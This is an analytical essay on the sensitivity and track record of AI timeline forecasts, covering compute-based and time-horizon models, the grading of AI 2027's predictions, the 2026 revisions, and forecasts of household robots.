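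Sobol indices don't show whether an input makes the date earlier or later, and their standard form assumes that the inputs are independent. Very late dates also have a lot of influence, because variance squares each date's distance from the mean. Some simulations never reach the milestone. In *Monte Carlo analysis*, the published results for Davidson's model, AI could automate the whole economy before 2100 in 89% of runs. A modeller can't calculate the variance of the date across all runs without making up dates for the other 11%, but could avoid this problem by splitting the variance of a different output, such as whether parity arrives before 2035.

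### Strong effects and wide ranges

In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa used conditional medians to compare the effects of the eight parameters in his model of AI research. He found that the parameters that delay 99% automation of AI R&D the most are β, which measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and 1/v, which measures how slowly growth in effective compute turns into automation. The rest have modest effects. Even the relative importance of labour and compute in research matters little, because both grow quickly in the model.

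The effect of 1/v is easy to calculate. Going from 50% to 99% automation raises the ratio of automated to unautomated work from 1 to 99. On Kwa's S-shaped curve, this requires effective compute to grow by a factor of

99^(1/v)

Effective compute must grow about 1,000-fold if 1/v is 1.5, the bottom of Kwa's range, and about 240-million-fold if it is 4.2, the top. If compute grows 2.6x a year and algorithms improve 5x, effective compute grows 13x a year, and the two cases take 2.7 and 7.5 years. These estimates leave out AI's help with research and the slowdown in compute growth that Kwa assumes after 2029. The slowdown would lengthen the second case more.

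The parameter β slows algorithmic progress as algorithms improve. If research effort stayed constant, a tenfold improvement in algorithms would cut their growth rate from 5x a year to 2.2x with β at 0.3, and to 1.2x with β at 1. In the full model, growing research effort offsets part of this slowdown. Kwa reports a median in 2034 even with β at 0.9, and says that 1/v has to exceed 3.6 to push the date into 2036. He concludes that a date after 2036 would require high values of both β and 1/v. By his figures, though, a value of 1/v near the top of its range could be enough by itself.

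An input that the modeller never varies can't show up as important. Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties, but every run of his model starts with algorithms improving 5x a year. Varying that rate in the calculation above, with 1/v at the middle of its range, shows how much it could matter:

- If algorithms improve 2.1x a year, the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues, going from 50% to 99% automation takes 7.7 years. At Epoch AI's central estimate of 6x, it takes 4.8.
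- Over Epoch AI's full range of 1x to 50x, it takes between 13.7 years and 2.7.

With the narrower range for algorithms, 1/v accounts for 78% of the variance and algorithmic progress for 20%. With the wider range, the shares become 22% and 72%. Both calculations treat all values in a range as equally likely, on a logarithmic scale for algorithms. The formula is the same in both cases, so the order reverses only because the wider range assumes more uncertainty about algorithms. A ranking of assumptions is therefore unreliable if the ranges are poorly chosen.

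### Forecasts based on time horizons

The largest shift in a published model's forecast date comes from the assumed shape of the time-horizon trend. Kwa reports that one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The date is also very sensitive to the present doubling time and to the horizon an Automated Coder needs.

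A simplified example shows why the trend's shape matters so much. Suppose the 80% horizon is 4 hours and the next doubling takes four months. The table shows how long it would take to complete 15 doublings, which would bring the horizon to about 65 work-years, and how long it would take to reach a horizon ten times that length.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Wait for 65 work-years | Wait for 650 work-years | Extra wait |
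|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 2.6 years | 2.8 years | 0.2 years |
| Same length | 5.0 years | 6.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 5% longer | 7.2 years | 9.6 years | 2.4 years |

Small changes in the length of each doubling accumulate over 15 doublings and also change how much the required horizon affects the date. A modeller who assumed that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and then varied only the required horizon, would conclude that it hardly affects the date. If each doubling were instead 5% longer than the last, the same test would give an effect 12 times as large.

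Different assumptions can also produce nearly the same date. On the AI Futures Model's website, the Automated Coder moves to January 2040 if each doubling is only 1% easier than the last, or to December 2039 if the present doubling time is lengthened to 9.5 months instead. A forecaster who expects it around 2040 could therefore hold either view about horizons.

Daniel Kokotajlo ran a similar test on his forecast for the Automated Coder. Assuming exponential instead of superexponential growth delays his date by five years, to 2034, but a four-month doubling time brings it back to 2030. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, he doubts that he should have kept his other parameters fixed. Under exponential growth, no AI ever reaches an infinite horizon, so a horizon of a given length can't mean that the AI is better than people at every shorter task and worse at every longer one. The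 horizon needed to replace a company's coders might therefore be different too. Changing one input at a time doesn't work well when that change alters the meaning of another input.

Errors in measuring today's horizons have mattered much less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how the results have become more sensitive to analysis choices as AI outgrows the available tasks. But even the largest cut from METR's March correction, 20%, equals about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the fastest rate of one doubling every 89 days. The correction also flattens the trend slightly, because it lowered earlier models' horizons by less. If only the end of a two-year series falls by 20%, the doubling time rises from 89 days to about 93. For a target ten doublings away, the two effects together delay the date by about two months.

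### Forecasts based on a compute requirement

In models that start from a compute requirement, the choice of requirement can move the date by a decade. The table applies the slow, central and fast growth rates from earlier to four of Cotra's biological anchors. We calculated all the waits from mid-2025, when Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Slow growth (4.2x a year) | Central growth (9.1x) | Fast growth (30x) |
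|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 3.2 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 8.8 years | 5.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Neural network, long horizon | 14.4 years | 9.4 years | 6.1 years |
| Evolution | 19.3 years | 12.5 years | 8.1 years |

At central growth, moving from the short-horizon anchor to the evolution anchor adds more than ten years to the wait. For the medium-horizon anchor, moving from fast growth to slow adds five years. But comparing the extremes ignores how likely they are, and Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. The growth rate matters more for the higher anchors, changing the wait by less than two years for the short-horizon anchor and by 11 years for the evolution anchor.

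In the Direct Approach, the two most uncertain inputs, the length of text and the slowness of the human judge, have equal and opposite effects on the compute requirement, so their relative importance depends only on how wide their ranges are. The requirement varies by about 13 orders of magnitude across Epoch AI's interval for the length, and by nearly 10 across its interval for the judge's slowness.

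However, the first interval covers 80% of the probability and the second only 70%. If we correct for this and assume bell-shaped distributions on a logarithmic scale, the length accounts for 56% of the variance from these two inputs and the judge for 44%. Measuring how quickly people can recognise a model's writing would therefore be almost as useful as settling what length of text the work requires, and would be much easier.

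According to *GATE*, the speed of automation depends mainly on the FLOP gap, the range of effective compute over which AI goes from doing few tasks to doing all of them. How much the gap affects a parity date depends on the milestone. The next table varies the gap and the requirement for full automation across GATE's ranges, assuming central growth and no feedback from AI to research or investment.

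| Milestone | Effect of varying the FLOP gap | Effect of varying the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Automation begins to rise | 4.5 years | 3.8 years |
| AI can do half of all tasks | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |
| AI can do all tasks | None | 8.3 years |

The FLOP gap matters most for the earliest milestone and has no effect on the last, because the point at which AI can do everything depends only on the requirement. A sensitivity result for "AI automation" in general would hide this difference. If software engineering is automated early and housework last, each needs its own ranking of assumptions, even within the same model.

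### How feedback can reverse an effect

In models where AI speeds up research, the FLOP gap also affects the date of full automation. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from significant to complete automation. It explains that, for a fixed final requirement, a faster takeoff means a longer wait for AI that can do all cognitive work, because useful AI arrives late when the gap is narrow and has less time to speed up research.

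A Monte Carlo simulation could wrongly suggest that a narrow gap brings the date forward if a modeller looks only at the correlation between the two. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, notes that the gap can't be larger than the distance between today's training runs and the requirement. Simulations with a low requirement therefore tend to have both a narrow gap and an early date, but the low requirement is responsible for the early date.

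In the published results, the year in which AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks is far more uncertain than the time it takes to get from there to 100%. The 80% interval for that year runs from 2027 to 2088, whereas going from 20% to 100% takes between 0.8 and 12.5 years in the runs that reach 100% by 2100. The most likely cause of the wide interval is the compute requirement, since its range covers so many orders of magnitude.

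The ranking of individual parameters deserves less trust. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the accompanying analysis of parameter importance superficial, even though the main simulation has 10,000 runs. Growth rates clearly matter too. The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's own settings predicted AI that could do almost everything by 2040, and that newer data on compute and algorithms move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

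### When the structure moves the date

A sensitivity analysis can vary only what the model contains. Davidson's model and Cotra's use the same distribution for the compute requirement, but Davidson's median is 2043 and Cotra's framework gives 2053. Davidson's date is ten years earlier because Davidson added larger maximum spending on a training run, AI that speeds up its own development, and the option of using enormous amounts of compute to run a less capable model.

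His takeoff estimates show how much each modelling step can change the result. A simple calculation that leaves out AI's contribution to research and economic growth puts the time from 20% to 100% automation at 8 years. Modelling human investment more carefully adds bottlenecks and raises the estimate to about 12. Including AI's contribution cuts it to about 5. The simulation, which draws its inputs at random, gives a median of about 3.

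When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model, its forecast date for the superhuman coder moved five years later. The breakdown of that delay is the best one published for a change in model structure. The table shows which parts of the delay came from new parameter values and which came from the new structure.

| Change in the new model | Approximate delay | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
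| New estimates for various parameters | 1 year | Values |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year | Values |
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years | Mainly structure |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year | Structure |

More than half of the first delay came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old parameters predicted. The two-year delay came partly from diminishing returns that the old model left out. The old model also assumed that AI halfway to the milestone would already provide a large speed-up. About half of the difference in that speed-up came from a bug, and the rest from how the old model interpolated between the present and the milestone.

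Switching from superexponential to exponential growth, the assumption critics argued about most, moved the old model's date by 20 months. Changes to how research was modelled moved the date by about three years. The old model had no parameter for experiment compute, so adjusting its parameters could not have revealed the omission. The new model gives only a 9% chance that the milestone arrives before the old model's median date.

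The number of years attributed to each change isn't exact, because the changes interact. Experiment compute matters more once AI supplies plenty of coding labour, so its share of the delay depends on whether the modeller adds it before or after changing the speed-up from AI. A modeller can check this by making the changes in several orders and averaging the results.

One structural assumption that is still open to question is that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at any scale. Davidson, like most modellers, assumes this. The reviewer of his draft argued that the saving grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues later found for transformers. From one comparison of transformers with LSTMs, the reviewer calculated that an advance of that kind would be worth about 150 times more than the model assumes by the time training runs grew from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP. Three such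 advances would be worth several million times more, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which is nearly seven years of progress at the central growth rate. The calculation extrapolates far beyond a small set of experiments, and nobody knows whether three more such advances will come, but few parameters in any of these models could move the date as much.

A second model with a different structure tests such choices better than a longer list of parameters does. Kwa built his partly for this purpose. It doesn't use time horizons or treat research taste separately, but its median of 2032 is close to the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder. He takes this to suggest that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he borrowed most of the larger model's framework and used an approximation of its compute path, and the two models'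 dates are for different milestones.

### Data and robots

There seems to be no comparable published analysis of data or embodiment. Davidson lists data and training environments among the inputs his model omits, and GATE leaves out data too. Davidson's model includes robots only indirectly; the reviewer notes that it represents robotics bottlenecks by giving physical capital a larger share of the economy. Varying that share could show how a shortage of machines affects economic growth, but not how long robots need to learn physical tasks such as making beds.

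The published rankings therefore apply mainly to software engineering. For household work, the robot data example at the start gives a first estimate: the amount of data needed contributes almost twice as much variance as the speed of collection. Expert-marked work gives a similar result. Suppose, using invented ranges, AI needs between 10,000 and 1 million assignments from a profession, and each takes between 5 and 167 hours to set and mark. The number of assignments accounts for 63% of the variance in the logarithm of the wait, and the hours per assignment account for 37%.

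In both examples, the most valuable measurement is how much data AI needs to reach human reliability. Developers could estimate it by training the same model on increasing amounts of data and recording how often it fails on new clients' work or in unfamiliar homes. But even a perfect estimate would change the parity date only in runs where data is the binding constraint, which was 73% of runs in the household simulation with independent gaps. A modeller should therefore calculate the sensitivity of the final date as well as of the data delay, because an input that dominates the delay can matter much less to a date that also depends on compute.

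## Checking forecasts against what happened

Nobody can check a predicted parity date before it arrives, but two parts of a model can be checked sooner: the growth rates it assumes for its inputs and what it implies AI should be able to do next year. Forecasters also revise their models, and the revisions show how much the date depends on evidence.

### Inputs

Astral Codex Ten compares the assumptions in Cotra's 2020 forecast and Davidson's 2023 model with Epoch AI's later data. Both came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But they didn't account for training runs getting longer, and they put algorithmic progress at 1.3x a year, compared with 3x in Epoch AI's data. Together, their assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Over five years,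 the assumed rate gives a 600-fold gain and the actual rate gives a 140,000-fold gain.

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest is a factor of about 1.3 a year, close to the 1.4x annual growth in the length of training runs.

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was Hernandez and Brown's finding that algorithmic efficiency in image recognition improved 1.7x a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a system that nobody has built. That adjustment explains about a third of her error. Most of the error came from the image-recognition figure, which was too low for frontier AI. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet, the task Hernandez and Brown measured,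 was easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

This check compares one estimate with another, because nobody can count algorithmic progress the way they count chips. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the long-run rate was about 2.1x a year, Cotra's 1.3x was still too low, but by a smaller margin.

John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer data in 2025. His *Takeoff speeds update* puts growth in effective compute at about 12x a year, against about 2.5x in the original interactive model, so the original underestimated growth by more than Astral Codex Ten's figures imply. By simple division, Davidson's 20-year wait, from 2023 to 2043, would end around 2034 with Astral Codex Ten's growth rates and around 2030 with Crox's. Astral Codex Ten reports that the full rerun also gives 2030. That date fits the AI Futures Project's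 reading of the late 2020s or early 2030s. Crox also assumed that AI could already automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks, so his new date doesn't come from the growth rates alone.

A rerun like this can make a model look better than it is. Astral Codex Ten notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but current opinion could be wrong too. A modeller who had known the real growth rates in 2020 might also have picked a higher compute requirement, to avoid a date that looked absurdly early. The requirement itself remains untested, and no estimate of it can be proved right or wrong until AI reaches the milestone. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating it was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong, whereas Astral Codex Ten's view is that her anchors have held up well.

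Cotra's range of dates is easier to criticise, because it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the model used fixed values for algorithmic efficiency and the fall in computing prices. Drawing them from ranges would have widened the forecast and might have shown Cotra that algorithms deserved more of her time.

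### Intermediate predictions

*AI 2027* is the most thoroughly graded forecast because it contains many dated numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a "pace of progress" for each one. A pace of 1x means progress matched the scenario, and 0.5x means it was half as fast.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
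| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo report as roughly 65%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They prefer to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, and they would rather track capabilities directly. That choice is sensible, but it lowers the grade by 10 to 20 points.

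The result also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a graph the project had shared, which contained an error. The project's forecast of how much AI speeds up research scored badly because its starting estimate was too high and progress was slower than predicted. A METR trial published after the scenario found that AI tools had slowed developers down, so the project cut its estimate for early 2025. In a reply to a reader, the project explains that its estimate for late 2025 is about where it had originally put early 2025.

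In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase came from dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, rather than from faster AI progress. One of the dropped predictions was for SWE-bench, where the actual gain was only about a fifth of the predicted gain. The largest remaining error concerned public attention to AI, which a survey showed hadn't grown. One commenter on the update argued that this prediction shouldn't count because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. Excluding it would have raised the grade further.

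The group converts a pace into a date by stretching the scenario, which begins in April 2025 and reaches the Automated Coder at the start of 2027:

date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

A pace of 75%, the figure Kokotajlo uses, gives mid-2027. The lowest grade, 58%, gives April 2028, and the highest, 90%, gives March 2027. The assumption that the pace will stay constant matters about as much as the choice of grade. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that a 65% pace would bring full coding automation in late 2027, or in mid-2028 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff.

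Grading a scenario early also reveals little about its later, steeper part. The three time-horizon curves from the previous section assume that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same time or 5% more. Their dates for a horizon of 65 work-years are up to 4.6 years apart, but after one year they predict horizons of 42, 32 and 29 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and a measurement that imprecise couldn't distinguish them. After two years, the predictions are about 1,660, 256 and 166 hours, and even a rough measurement could rule out the fastest curve.

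Other forecasters have guessed both too high and too low. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of 2025; the actual figure was 81%. But they predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual combined revenue. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert substantially underestimated recent progress on benchmarks. A group can overestimate one measure and underestimate another, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts is weak evidence about the accuracy of its dates for AI matching humans.

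The link between benchmarks and dates is disputed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But a forecaster who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work can expect rapid gains on them and still give a late date. Even if all of that forecaster's score predictions were correct, the date could still be wrong.

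Some predictions are too vague to grade as simply true or false. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as "mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to evaluate. The programmer Victor Taelin made a more specific prediction, which was false. He offered to bet up to $100,000 that his project would have AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as proving theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could.

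Forecasts given as probabilities should be scored rather than marked right or wrong. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and none did. The Brier score squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), so his forecast scores 0.36. A 10% forecast would have scored 0.01, and lower is better. One failure doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but a forecaster with many such scores is probably overconfident.

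Forecasters can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing on a test in advance. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes counting Anthropic's prediction as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of the things the prediction implies. At minimum, it implies full or nearly full automation of AI R&D. Redwood Research expects the prediction to fail, but warns that outsiders may have to wait to find out if companies keep their best models internal.

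### What the 2026 revisions show

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project lists several causes, only some of which are news about AI:

| Change | Type |
|---|---|
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New data |
| Switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | New measurement suite |
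| Doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | New data, new suite and reanalysis of old results |
| Required 80% horizon cut from 3 years to 1 (Kokotajlo) | Changed threshold |

A simple calculation can separate the effects of the last two changes. Suppose the 80% horizon is 2 hours and grows exponentially. It reaches three work-years in 5.3 years if it doubles every 5.5 months, and in 3.9 years if it doubles every 4 months. Lowering the threshold to one work-year cuts the 3.9 years to 3.3. Faster growth accounts for 63% to 73% of the total reduction, depending on which change the modeller makes first. Kokotajlo's model gives a smaller shift because it also includes superexponential growth and AI's help with research. The group reports no change of threshold for Lifland, whose date moved at least as far, so faster measured growth was probably the main cause for him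 too.

Kokotajlo lowered the threshold because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The same model had also helped convince him that horizons were growing faster. This risks counting the same evidence twice, unless Opus 4.6 impressed him in ways that time horizons don't measure.

A forecaster who can predict the next revision should make it now, so we would hope to see revisions in both directions. The forecasters' dates did move both ways, getting later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo broke this rule in December 2025, when he wrote that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and expected his next update to go that way, but left his median unchanged. The rule applies strictly to probabilities, such as the chance of an Automated Coder by 2029, and medians can drift a little without breaking it, but some of the April revision was still foreseeable.

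New data should also usually narrow the range of dates. The AI Futures Project expects this on average, but points out that evidence against short timelines could widen the range. Ruling out early dates shifts probability to later decades, when compute and staff grow more slowly and each remaining step takes longer.

The August update made the dates slightly earlier and added two ways to estimate the compute that an Automated Coder requires. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI:

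time to Automated Coder = d × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which AI can replace the coders, and d is the doubling time of uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's medians for these are 2x, 20x and 5 months, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. Today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which is probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey averaged 4x. With the other values fixed, 1.04x moves the date to spring 2030 and 4x moves it to September 2027.

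The group's full model lets uplift accelerate, so it gives earlier dates. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August post quotes Kokotajlo's uplift-based forecast as having a median of October 2027 and an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

Kokotajlo found that methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people guessed the parameters for every method. They tried not to look at the results before choosing parameters, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased, and Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he set his values. Readers also objected that revenue can rise through wider adoption or generous financing while AI's abilities stay the same.

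The update also clarified that the dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts were unclear on this, so a change in the median could partly reflect the new condition. The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. If 2028 passes without an Automated Coder and governments have restricted training, people will have to argue about what would have happened without the restrictions.

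Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for AI that beats top experts have not moved closer together as evidence has accumulated. A reader pointed this out in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* discussion, and Lifland agreed that it was somewhat concerning. The two share a model and see mostly the same data, so the gap between their dates gives a rough idea of how much judgement still matters. The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by late November.

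### Driverless cars and household robots

Forecasts about physical work have a longer record of missed dates. In 2016, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither prediction came true. Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, and Tesla launched a small service in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars.

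Whether a forecast was right depends heavily on its wording. A forecast of the first public driverless rides by 2020 would have been right, while a forecast of widespread use was wrong by years. Both men were also promoting their companies, so their dates are poor evidence of what neutral forecasters believed. Still, driverless cars that worked in one suitable area could not yet make most journeys, and household robots may have a similar problem because they also have to leave familiar surroundings.

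AI researchers had less commercial interest in their forecasts, but they also expected laundry-folding robots too early. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median forecast was that a robot would fold clothes as well and as fast as a clothing store employee in about six years, or roughly 2022. According to Rivière and Denain, robots in February 2026 could fold basic laundry in the lab but were still several times slower than people. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for the same task was 2033.

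A modeller could use Rivière and Denain's five grades to check a household forecast before its parity date. For example, a modeller who expects parity in 2032 could state when laundry folding should reach "pilot deployment", in how many homes, and how often the robot may fail. If that date passes without a pilot, the modeller should probably revise the parity date without waiting for 2032.

### Why backtesting is hard

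A backtest fits a model to data up to some past date and checks whether it predicts what came next. This works for compute or time horizons, which have several years of history. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa says a backtest probably isn't feasible for his model, because its main effect is AI R&D automation, which barely existed before 2025.

This is because, in his equations, automating 5% of research tasks raises human labour on each remaining task by about 5%. With α at 0.2, that adds only 1% to research output. Even automating 37.5% of tasks adds only about 10%. Models with and without the feedback loop would therefore fit the years before 2025 almost equally well, although their forecasts for the 2030s can differ.

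The alternative is to write down what the model predicts next. Kwa's S-shaped curve gives the following values for January 2027, starting from 37.5% automation in January 2026 and with effective compute growing 13x a year. The calculation leaves out changes in that growth rate during the year.

| 1/v (how slowly compute turns into automation) | Automated share of AI R&D | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|
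| 1.5 | 77% | 4.3x |
| 2.85 | 60% | 2.5x |
| 4.2 | 52% | 2.1x |

A good measurement of uplift in early 2027 could rule out part of Kwa's range for one of the two parameters that affect his date most. Staff surveys probably aren't good enough, because their results differ from those of controlled trials by more than the rows differ from each other.

Past trends also become harder to use in forecasts as AI contributes more to progress. The AI Futures Project had assumed that today's rate of progress was roughly what people would achieve without AI. It changed this assumption in August because AI now contributes a noticeable share, and keeping it would have made the forecast date for the Automated Coder too early.

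### Warning signs in a forecast

- It makes no prediction for the next year or two that could turn out wrong.
- Its date depends on a growth rate from a single study of a different kind of task.
- Its authors changed the milestone, the threshold or the conditions, but compare the new date with the old one as if only the evidence had changed.
- It counts agreement between several methods as confirmation, although the same people chose the inputs for all of them.
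- Its authors say which way they expect to revise it, but haven't done so yet.
- It forecasts physical work from demonstrations in prepared settings and gives no failure rate for unfamiliar ones.
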